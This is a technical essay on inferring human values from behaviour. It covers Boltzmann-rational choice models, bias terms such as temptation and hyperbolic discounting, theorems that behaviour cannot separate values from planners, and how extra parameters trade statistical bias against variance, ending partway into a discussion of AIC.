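# When adding structure to models of human error makes value inference worse

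## Inferring values from behaviour, and the models of human error it uses

Value inference means working out what people want from what they do. Recommender systems use clicks for this, economists use purchases and job changes, roboticists use demonstrations of a task, and AI companies use the choices that raters make between two answers from a language model. The result is a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score for how much a person values them.

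Computer scientists call inferring values from recorded actions inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Economists were already studying much the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at closely related equations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters and data from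 110 million trips.

The awkward word in Ng and Russell's formulation is "optimal". People forget, misjudge, put things off and give in to temptation, so what they do reflects their mistakes as well as their values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, separate the two by treating behaviour as the output of a planner, meaning the procedure, errors included, that turns a person's reward function into action:

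behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour. To infer the reward function behind it, the observer must assume a planner, which maps reward functions to behaviour. This assumed planner is the human model. Even treating people as perfectly rational is a human model, though a poor one. Two observers with different human models can infer different values from the same behaviour.

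### The standard simple model

Most researchers assume the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options available

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose soup is worth 2 to someone and a sandwich is worth 1. This person orders soup 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of ordering the sandwich approaches zero. When one action leads to others, as in a walk across town, an action's value includes the later rewards it makes possible as well as the immediate one.

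An observer can also run the formula backwards to infer values from orders. If soup makes up 73% of the orders, an observer who assumes β = 1 will conclude that soup is worth one unit more than the sandwich, while one who assumes β = 0.5 will conclude that it is worth two units more. The orders determine only the product of β and the gap in value, which is why, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, nobody can estimate β without a calibration case whose reward is already known.

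Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, for a person who on average comes within a set distance of the best available reward. The larger that distance, the lower β. They also show that the formula applies to several kinds of behaviour if each is treated as a choice: a comparison is a choice between the two options shown, a demonstration is a choice among all the demonstrations the person could have given, and switching a robot off is a choice against leaving it on.

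Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always pick their best option, but their choices look random because they respond to things the observer cannot see. The same noise therefore represents human error in one literature and unrecorded good reasons in the other, and because the formula is identical, an observer cannot tell from the choices which it is.

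*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents the Boltzmann-rational model as the standard account of human decision-making, with β usually a fixed constant. Rohin Shah, lead author of the 2019 planner paper, defended the model in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He said that a usable human model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions as more probable, and that the Boltzmann-rational model does both while assuming little else. Shah also described how it fails. When a person makes the same mistake every time, the model can account for it as chance or as a sign that the person likes the result. After enough repetitions, chance becomes too unlikely an explanation, and the mistake is interpreted as a preference.

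### Ways of adding structure

A simple human model has only random error and at most one or two parameters. The argument for adding more structure is that random error averages out as data accumulate, while systematic error does not. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who models only random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate such work can tell the two apart.

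Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add the case of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A human model might predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. A model can therefore have high predictive accuracy (how well it predicts behaviour given the reward) but low inferential accuracy (how well it recovers the reward given the behaviour).

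The most direct way to add structure is to name a bias and fix its size. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) catalogues biases, each made by altering one part of the equation for optimal planning. That equation scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Cutting the planning off after a few steps models a short-sighted person, tilting the probabilities towards good outcomes models an optimist, and weighting losses more than gains models someone averse to loss. Each alteration is a bias term, a part of the human model that represents a systematic error, and has a number for its strength. A designer who decides that people look exactly three steps ahead has fixed that number. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a related limitation. Its simulated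 people plan a little, act, and plan again, which lets a system infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it.

A more cautious designer estimates the strength together with the reward function. The smallest step is to fit β, as Ghosal and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which keeps the model simple and adds only one number to estimate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) goes further by modelling people who are still learning what they like and whose estimates of their own rewards approach the true values over time.

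A designer can also train a neural network to act as the planner instead of naming specific biases. Shah and colleagues trained one that takes a map of the environment and a reward function and outputs behaviour. They could not train it from behaviour alone because, by an impossibility theorem, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner. They had to assume either that they knew the true rewards on some tasks or that the people they observed were close to optimal.

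All of these count as "richer" than the Boltzmann-rational model, but the word covers both models that add adjustable parameters and models that don't. Adding a bias of fixed size changes the behaviour that each reward function predicts without adding a parameter, so the new model may well fit the record worse than the old one. If the size of the bias is instead estimated from the record, the simple model becomes the special case where the bias is zero. The larger model's best fit can then never be worse, so an improvement in fit is weak evidence that the bias is real. Many designs fall in between, such as an estimated bias with a strong prior expectation about its size, or a network that starts out as an optimal planner and changes only as far as the data require. Stuart Armstrong, in *What are biases anyway*, points out that the term "bias" itself covers mathematical objects of quite different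 types.

### Alice and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues illustrate the appeal of structure with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, but she stops at a doughnut branch on the way and eats there. Her behaviour seems to make no sense, because the other branch was closer to where she started if she wanted doughnuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

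Their explanation is hyperbolic discounting. A reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. People who discount like this take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice is also "naive" in the economists' sense, meaning she plans as if her later self will weigh things the way she does now. She intends to eat well and does not foresee that the smell of doughnuts will tempt her.

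In an example with invented numbers, the nearer doughnut branch is 2 steps from the start, the branch on Alice's route is 3 steps away and the café is 5. A doughnut is worth 6, k = 1, and there is no random noise. At the start, the nearer branch counts for 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and the café for a sixth of its value, so Alice heads for the café only if it is worth more than 12. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts in full and the café, two steps further on, counts for a third of its value, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 18. The café must therefore be worth between 12 and 18 to her, at least twice the value of the doughnut she ate. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gives a similar answer. It infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, though not by so much that she could have resisted.

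The same calculations show that estimating a bias, instead of assuming a fixed size for it, can leave the café's value less certain. If k is 0, no value of the café fits the walk. If k could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the café could be worth anything from 10.5 to 30.

Evans and colleagues estimated preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together, and found that short records of behaviour often fit several explanations. Beth has the same tastes as Alice but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. Her choice looks like self-control, but if the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

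In the last example from Evans and colleagues, an agent eats doughnuts on two occasions and at the café on one. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the café trip included the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café, which does not rule out an even split. The agent is fictional and has no true preference to check against, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

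### Early warnings

A year before the doughnut paper, Christiano (2015), in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, considered a version of the problem with unlimited data and computing power. The observer has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and needs to find only a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open. To do better than its user, an AI system must know which parts of the user's behaviour to disregard, and that requires a model of the user's mistakes. Christiano wrote, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." The usual advice in machine learning, to make the model more accurate, doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model of behaviour leads the system to imitate the user's mistakes too. Simple error models had been good enough for narrow tasks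 like driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted they would be good enough for designing a city.

One response is to write in a specific model of human biases, accept that it will be incomplete and inaccurate, and improve it as failures come to light. Shah raised this possibility in a note introducing a reprint of Steinhardt (2017), *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, and expected such a model to do better than the assumption of an optimal human. That may be true, but that assumption is easy to improve on. The simpler Boltzmann-rational model also does better in many cases, so any added structure has to outperform that model.

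Steinhardt's own essay is more pessimistic. It is about misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and how the world (here, people) behaves. A misspecified model may predict well and still give wrong values for quantities that nobody observes, such as a reward function. More data won't fix this. If you fit a straight line to a curve, the slope depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from, however many points there are. Steinhardt suggested requiring good predictions across many hypothetical situations, not only the observed one. Four weeks later, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) conceded in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is not enough for inferring values. A smoker in denial might carry on smoking in almost any hypothetical situation, so the theory that he values smoking would predict very well even if it were wrong.

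Their essay has arguments for both sides. Against simple models, they simulate a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. But they also imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99% of the days. The true theory, that the work serves the goal, predicts all of them if its details are perfect, but a small error in the details can lower its accuracy below 99%. Selecting the human model with the best predictive accuracy would then give the wrong model and a very wrong reward function.

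Added structure can do harm in four ways. It can cause overfitting, where the extra parameters fit chance features of a limited sample and the estimates get worse on new data. It can cause absorption, where a true preference is attributed to a bias term or a bias to the reward function, as when someone who happily eats doughnuts is modelled as valuing health highly but lacking willpower. It can destroy identifiability, so that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one reward function, because a new bias term may let several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. It can also correct only one of several errors. For example, someone who puts work off but also overestimates how long it will take may start at about the right time, and a model that allows only for the procrastination will greatly overestimate how much the work matters to them.

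## Proofs about what behaviour cannot separate

Researchers can work out without collecting data whether behaviour identifies a reward function, by assuming an observer has unlimited records of that behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018, *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*) proved that if the observer must also infer the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Economists already knew that choices alone cannot separate what people want from how patient they are.

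### Every reward function fits

Mindermann and Armstrong assume an observer who knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must then split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

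The first theorem states that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs the observed behaviour. This planner is absurd as psychology, but the observed behaviour doesn't rule it out. To exclude it, the observer needs assumptions about which planners are plausible, and those assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself. A probabilistic approach has the same problem. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners, weighted by how plausible each planner is, so it can't be calculated without those weights.

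Behaviour also fails to identify the reward function when the planner does respond to it. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R. A traveller who takes the fastest route to the airport may want to catch the plane, or may want to miss it and have picked the worst possible means of doing so at every step. The same ambiguity arises with imperfect planners. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) then produce the same behaviour, mistakes included.

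Mistaken beliefs can plausibly have the same effect, and are a more believable cause of it. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong's appendix, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to lose, because she hopes to charm her opponent, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

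A robot cannot protect itself by acting cautiously either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the robot does, it falls short of the best outcome under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. If no reward function has been ruled out, the true reward function could be one of these.

### Why simplicity does not help

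Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three compatible pairs that are very simple and plainly wrong:

- a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
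- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

On these accounts the person wants nothing, or wants precisely what they do at every moment, or wants precisely to avoid it.

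These three pairs are close to the simplest possible. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A programmer who has that program can write each of the three pairs with a few extra lines, so their lengths are within a small constant of the minimum. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is also short, since it is only a couple of minus signs longer than (p, R). A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

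These results hold for any programming language in which the basic operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. They would fail in a language where the true pair has the one-character program "0", but only someone who already knew the true pair could design that language.

Mindermann and Armstrong's last claim, that the true pair is much more complex than the three wrong ones, is a conjecture. They argue informally that a correct account of human error has to include many details, such as how far an irrelevant number raises the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it affects the price of wine less. People's judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so an account that matches those judgements contains information that the behaviour does not. The result about reversed values does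 not depend on this argument. Statistical penalties on extra parameters guard against overfitting, which is a separate problem because the observer here has no sampling noise to fit.

### Normative assumptions

To choose among the compatible pairs, an observer needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish. Two examples are "people usually get closer to what they want when they have time to think" and "nobody values pain for its own sake". Mindermann and Armstrong compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share normative assumptions that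 they did not get from observation alone.

The theorem applies only to an observer who considers every conceivable planner, and nobody builds a system like that. A Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β assumes that people do better than chance, which already excludes the planner that ignores rewards and the planner that minimises them.

It does not exclude everything, though. Rawat and Rust point out that an economist can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The resulting model fits perfectly and closely resembles the pair in which people want exactly what they do. It gives the right difference in value for a single choice between soup and a sandwich, but it can be badly wrong for a sequence of actions. For example, a commuter who walks to the station each morning would get a reward for each step along the usual streets and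 none for reaching work. If the station closed, the model's predictions would be poor and its advice would be worse.

The theorem matters for structured models because each planner a designer adds to the set can introduce new compatible pairs, and one extra parameter is enough to do this.

### Doughnuts, salad and temptation

Suppose a person at a lunch counter picks a doughnut over a salad 73% of the time. As with the soup and the sandwich, β = 1 implies that the doughnut is worth about 1 more than the salad. We call this difference the value gap.

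Now add a bias term b for temptation, which raises the odds of choosing the doughnut without making it any more valuable to the person:

P(doughnut) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value gap + b)))

The record now fixes only the sum, value gap + b = 1. The person may like doughnuts more and feel no temptation (value gap = 1, b = 0), may like the two equally and be tempted (0, 1), or may prefer salad and be strongly tempted (−1, 2). All three pairs predict that the person picks the doughnut 73% of the time, so observing more lunches could not distinguish them.

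Common estimation methods can hide the fact that behaviour cannot separate the value gap from temptation. If a designer gives the two identical bell-shaped priors centred on zero, the best estimate is (0.5, 0.5) whatever their true values. If the designer makes the prior for temptation twice as wide, the estimate moves to (0.2, 0.8). The split between the two numbers comes entirely from the prior, even though the output looks like a measurement of temptation.

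The obvious remedy is to collect a different kind of choice. Suppose the same person also orders lunch a week ahead, picking the salad 73% of the time. If temptation has no force at that distance, the week-ahead orders show the true value gap of −1, so temptation at the counter must be 2 and the person really prefers salad. Most people would probably find this reading natural, and using a model with hyperbolic discounting encourages it.

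The new data do establish something, namely that the pull towards the doughnut is 2 units stronger at the counter than a week before. They do not establish which of the two occasions is free of bias. People who order ahead may be choosing for an idealised self who never gets hungry, or trying to impress whoever reads the order form. With one bias term for each occasion there are two equations and three unknowns, and several assumptions complete them equally well:

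| Assumption | Value gap | Bias at the counter | Bias a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias a week ahead | −1 (prefers salad) | 2 | 0 |
| Equal and opposite biases | 0 (indifferent) | 1 | −1 |
| No bias at the counter | 1 (prefers the doughnut) | 0 | −2 |

Every row predicts both records perfectly, so the inferred values depend on the assumption about where bias is absent, which is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense. A simple model with a single value gap cannot fit both records. Given equal numbers of each kind of order, it produces an unintended compromise in which the person is indifferent and very noisy.

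The rationality parameter β adds another ambiguity because, as in the soup example, choices determine only the product of β and the values. The values (−1, 2) with β = 1 therefore predict the same lunches as (−0.5, 1) with β = 2.

This is harmless for one person with one β, because multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. It matters when a system compares people, or compares one person's choices in different settings. If someone picks one film over another 73% of the time, and one medical treatment over another just as often, a single β implies that the two gaps in value are equal. But if the person is more careful about medicine, and their β there is twice as large, the medical gap is half the size of the film gap. A designer who fits a separate β for each setting can't compare the gaps without outside information that links the settings.

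As long as β is positive, the confound affects only the apparent strength of a preference, not its direction. If β can be negative, the direction is ambiguous too. A person with β = −1 and a value gap of −1 picks the doughnut 73% of the time, just like a person with β = 1 and a value gap of 1. This two-parameter model therefore has the same ambiguity as the example of the maximiser and the minimiser.

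### Patience and preference

In economics, the best-studied case of this problem is the discount factor γ, the weight a person gives to a reward one period away relative to the same reward now. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that if an economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random noise, and the present and future value of one reference option, then exactly one set of rewards for the other options fits a record of choices over time. If the economist fixes those things differently, another set of rewards fits just as well, so no record of choices can show that the discount factor is wrong. Magnac and Thesmar cite as one consequence an earlier result by the economist Charles Manski, that any model of people who plan ahead makes the same predictions as some model in which they do not think about the future at all.

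An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose 73% of apprentices choose a training course over an ordinary shift, and the course brings a later benefit worth 10. With β = 1 and the shift as the zero point, the choices fix only one sum:

immediate enjoyment of the course + 10γ = 1

If γ is 0.9, the apprentices dislike the course intensely (−8) and put up with it for the benefit. If γ is 0, they enjoy it (1) and ignore the benefit. An employer deciding whether to make the course more pleasant would reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used.

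Unknown beliefs make it even harder to infer rewards from behaviour, because people act on what they expect to happen, which may differ from what does happen. For a model with 10 situations and 3 actions in each, Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns, made up of one discount factor, 20 rewards and 300 numbers for what people expect each action to lead to. The record of behaviour supplies only 20 independent choice probabilities from which to estimate them. Economists usually remove the 300 numbers by assuming that people's expectations are correct.

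People may also not discount with a constant γ. Skalse and Abate (2024) study people who discount hyperbolically or in any other pattern in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their running example, a naive person joins a gym and then never exercises, much as Alice set off for the café but ate doughnuts. A sophisticated person foresees the lapse, as Beth did, and does not join.

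Skalse and Abate then suppose that the observer has unlimited data, knows exactly how the person discounts, and knows whether the person is naive or sophisticated. Even then, the observer cannot work out what the person ought to do if the person's relative weight on a reward one step away differs from γ. In nearly every environment where episodes end, every reward function has a counterpart that produces identical behaviour from that person but has a different best policy for someone who discounts steadily at γ.

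For example, someone might stay out late on 73% of evenings and give the next morning half weight. The late night may be worth 1, with no after-effects, or it may be worth 6 and be followed by a hangover worth −10, which also totals 1 at half weight (6 − 5). The person behaves the same way in both cases and has no choice about the hangover once the evening is over, so an observer cannot tell from their choices which case is real. An adviser who thinks the morning deserves a weight of 0.9 would recommend staying out in the first case (1) and going home in the second (6 − 9 = −3).

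This result suggests that a system may be unable to correct a bias even when researchers have described it correctly, contrary to a common hope for structured models. Correcting a known bias takes more information than predicting the behaviour of someone who has it. If the person had weighted the morning at 0.9 all along, any two reward functions that fitted the evenings would also have led to the same advice about evenings, and the ambiguity would have done no harm. The ambiguity becomes harmful when the adviser weights the future differently from the person, as it must to correct a bias in discounting.

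### What restores identifiability

Researchers have found several ways to determine what a single record of behaviour leaves ambiguous. All of them either add information about the reward function or keep the planner fixed while something else changes.

The most direct way around this is to watch people on tasks where the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, where researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, they could then infer what players believe about their chances from where they choose to serve. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of people reading serialised fiction one episode at a time. Fixing the reward for quitting at zero was enough to separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their anticipation of the next. Shah and colleagues'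 planner network also relied on tasks with known rewards.

At the lunch counter, a researcher could offer two snacks that the person is known to like equally, one in plain view and one in a cupboard. If the person takes the visible one 88% of the time, the temptation of seeing food is 2, and the value gap between doughnut and salad is −1. The calculation also assumes that a doughnut on display tempts as much as the test snack does. Researchers can examine that assumption by trying other snacks, but they have no similar way to examine the claim that week-ahead orders are free of bias.

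Rawat and Rust note that if economists fix the reward of one action in every situation and get it wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. The model's rewards are then false, and its forecasts for new conditions may be too.

Varying the environment can also help. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study changes that affect future rewards but not present ones, such as news about the quality of games due for release on a console. In the example of the apprentices, suppose the later benefit of the course rises from 10 to 12. If γ is 0, enrolment stays at 73%. If γ is 0.5, it rises to 88%, and if γ is 0.9, it rises to 94%. An observer can therefore infer γ from the change in enrolment, and then use γ to infer how much the apprentices enjoy the course.

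Abbring and Daljord proved that this reasoning is not sufficient in general, although economists had often treated it as if it were. Over longer horizons the future values also depend on γ, so the equation can have more than one solution. Excluding values of γ very close to 1, the number of solutions is finite, which is still a large improvement on leaving every value possible. The assumption also makes the model testable, because some patterns of choice would contradict it, whereas the unrestricted model is compatible with any pattern.

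Rawat and Rust report two related theorems. An observer can identify someone's rewards up to a constant by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, and can identify both rewards and discount factors by watching experts who plan over different horizons. In the late-nights example, selling a hangover cure in the morning would be enough, since what the person would give up for it shows how bad the hangover is.

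These theorems are consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's result, in which the observer already knows what the person would do everywhere. The theorems assume that the person uses the same known kind of planner in every environment. If the planner is unrestricted, it can prescribe a separate response to each new environment, so varying the environment adds no information about what the person values.

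Even when an agent is perfectly rational, its past behaviour can fail to determine what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses AI agents that always choose what is best according to their own understanding of cause and effect. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects patients. The question is which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two causal models explain everything the AI has done so far but lead to opposite choices. From its past behaviour, an observer can conclude only that the advantage of one treatment over the other is between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. In other cases the limits are tight enough to rule out a decision. The agent's goal is known, so the ambiguity lies in its beliefs. Allowing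 for errors of reasoning could only widen these limits.

The third kind of remedy is to intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among several options, each with an unknown probability of success, and learns from the results. The observer sees only the picks. Some users misperceive results, for instance by mistaking some failures for successes.

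If the misperception happens at fixed rates, the observer can never detect it from the user's picks. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and a user registers 90% of successes as successes but also 30% of failures. The options then appear to succeed 78% and 54% of the time, and an unbiased user facing options with those true rates would make the same picks with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on picks alone can detect the bias better than guessing, and in their simulations the classifiers they trained were right 50% of the time. The harm depends on what the observer wants to know. In this example, the better option still looks better to the user, so the user's ranking is unchanged. The ranking would reverse only if the user registered failures as successes more often than they registered real successes as successes.

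Confirmation bias is different because users who have it dismiss failures more readily the more confident they already are. Biechy and colleagues show that such a user can settle permanently on an inferior option. By round 1,000 of one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. This stubbornness also makes the bias detectable, because if the observer makes one option fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. They prove that a finite run of failures can separate the two types to any chosen accuracy. In one simulated case, the guarantee required 260 rounds, but 16 forced failures were enough to separate the types well. A gentler version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds.

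The guarantee holds only if the observer knows in advance what form the bias would take and both types of user start the test with the same beliefs. An unbiased user with very firm beliefs would also persist for a while. Forced failures can also be useless for detecting misperception at fixed rates, and will be if the user always recognises a failure. It is an open question whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues tested only simulated users. They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

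Some questions can be answered without identifying the reward function, because every reward function compatible with the behaviour implies the same answer. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that economists can predict certain responses to a policy change even when the rewards are not identifiable.

### The assumption inside a simple model

A defender of structured models can reply that all of this applies to simple models too. The Boltzmann-rational account of the lunch counter assumes a value gap of 1 and no temptation, which is one of the pairs that fit the data under the richer model. Choosing it means assuming that temptation is exactly zero, and the data support that value no better than those in the other pairs. On this view, the structured model makes explicit an ambiguity that was already there.

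The reply is logically correct, and common practice supports it. Abbring and Daljord observe that economists usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, often without economic justification. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) add that, until recently, most proofs that rewards are identifiable assumed that the other parts of the model were known. Simple models leave some ambiguity about the reward even when their assumptions hold. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that under most human models, including those that assume optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, several reward functions fit the same behaviour.

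A model that fixes temptation at 2 yields a single answer, but so does the simple model, which fixes it at zero. Identifiability therefore gives no reason to prefer either, and the better estimate comes from the model whose assumption is closer to the truth. If β is known and the true temptation is b, the simple model gets the value gap wrong by b, and a model that fixes temptation at another number is off by the difference between that number and b. The correction reduces the error if it lies between zero and 2b, and increases it if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true size. With a true temptation of 0.5, assuming 0.8 cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.3, and assuming 1.2 raises it to 0.7.

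A model that estimates temptation from the lunch record alone has no such limit on its error, because the record does not restrict the estimate. It improves on the simple model only if the designer reports the whole range of answers. Someone who is confident, from other evidence, that temptation lies between 0 and 1.5 can conclude that the value gap lies between −0.5 and 1. That range does not yet settle which lunch the person prefers, so a system using it should ask or test before changing the menu. If the system acts on a single estimate from the range, it may do worse than the simple model, and more lunches of the same kind will never reveal the mistake.

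## Statistical theory on when extra parameters make an estimate worse

Even when the record separates a bias from the person's values, estimating the bias makes the estimate of those values less precise, because the same finite set of choices must now supply two estimates instead of one. Whether a bias term is worth this loss of precision depends on how large the bias is and how long the record is.

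### Error from assumptions and error from chance

Imagine many observers who each watch the same person for the same number of lunches and estimate the value gap between doughnut and salad. Their estimates differ by chance, and they may also be wrong on average. Statisticians call the average miss the bias of the estimate. This is a property of the method and not of the person, so the term here is "statistical bias". The chance part of each miss averages zero, so when the misses are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears:

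average squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance

The variance is the average squared size of the chance part, and its square root is the standard error.

Suppose the person likes doughnuts and salad equally, but seeing a doughnut adds 0.225 to its pull (with β = 1). The canteen displays its doughnuts on eight days out of nine and keeps them in a cupboard on the ninth. The observer has data on 400 lunches and assumes that a doughnut out of sight doesn't tempt anyone.

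A simple model leaves out temptation and pools all 400 lunches. Its estimate of the value gap is 0.2 too high on average, with a standard error of 0.1, so its mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. A structured model that estimates temptation has almost no statistical bias, but only the 44 or so cupboard days give it information about the value gap, so its standard error is 0.3 and its mean squared error is 0.09. The simple model gives the better estimate, even though only the structured model's assumption is true.

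Longer records reduce only the variance:

| Lunches | Error of the simple model | Error of the structured model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 800 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1,600 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 4,000 | 0.041 | 0.009 |

The two models are equally accurate at 800 lunches, and the structured model is more accurate beyond that. If temptation were half as strong, the squared statistical bias would be a quarter as large, and the models would not be equally accurate until 3,200 lunches. Modelling a weak human bias can therefore make the estimate worse when the record is short, even if it would improve the estimate with a longer record.

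This is different from non-identifiability, which more data can't fix. More lunches improve the structured model's estimate only because some of them fall on cupboard days. If the canteen hid its doughnuts one day in a hundred, 400 lunches would include four useful ones and the standard error would be about 1. The model would be non-identifiable if the canteen never hid them, however many lunches were recorded.

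Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, argues that this loss of precision is a general tendency when statisticians expand a Bayesian model. The smallest example adds a second explanatory variable to a regression that has one. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the estimate of the original coefficient stays as precise as before. The more strongly they are correlated, the less precise it becomes, and by the usual formula a correlation of 0.9 multiplies its variance by about five. Cademartori also finds that expansions that preserve precision tend to make it harder to detect that the model is wrong. These results are bounds, which may be loose for any particular model.

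An observer can compromise between assuming that temptation is zero and estimating it freely by using a prior that pulls the estimate towards zero without fixing it there. With 400 lunches, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.225 lowers the error in the value gap to about 0.037, which is lower than with either model alone. This gain depends on the prior being about right. If temptation were 0.6, the same prior would give an error of about 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the structured model without the prior and 0.29 for the simple model.

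### Criteria that penalise extra parameters

The observer in this example does not know the true temptation, so they cannot tell which row of the table applies. They also cannot choose a model by comparing how well each fits the record, because a model with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well. If the observer adds a term for Tuesdays, for example, it will fit whatever happened by chance to be odd about the Tuesdays in the record, even though Tuesdays make no difference.

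Statisticians measure fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole record. In a large sample, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the record by half a unit on average, and lowers that of a new record of the same length by half a unit. The fit therefore overstates the model's performance on new data by about one unit per parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this:

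AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

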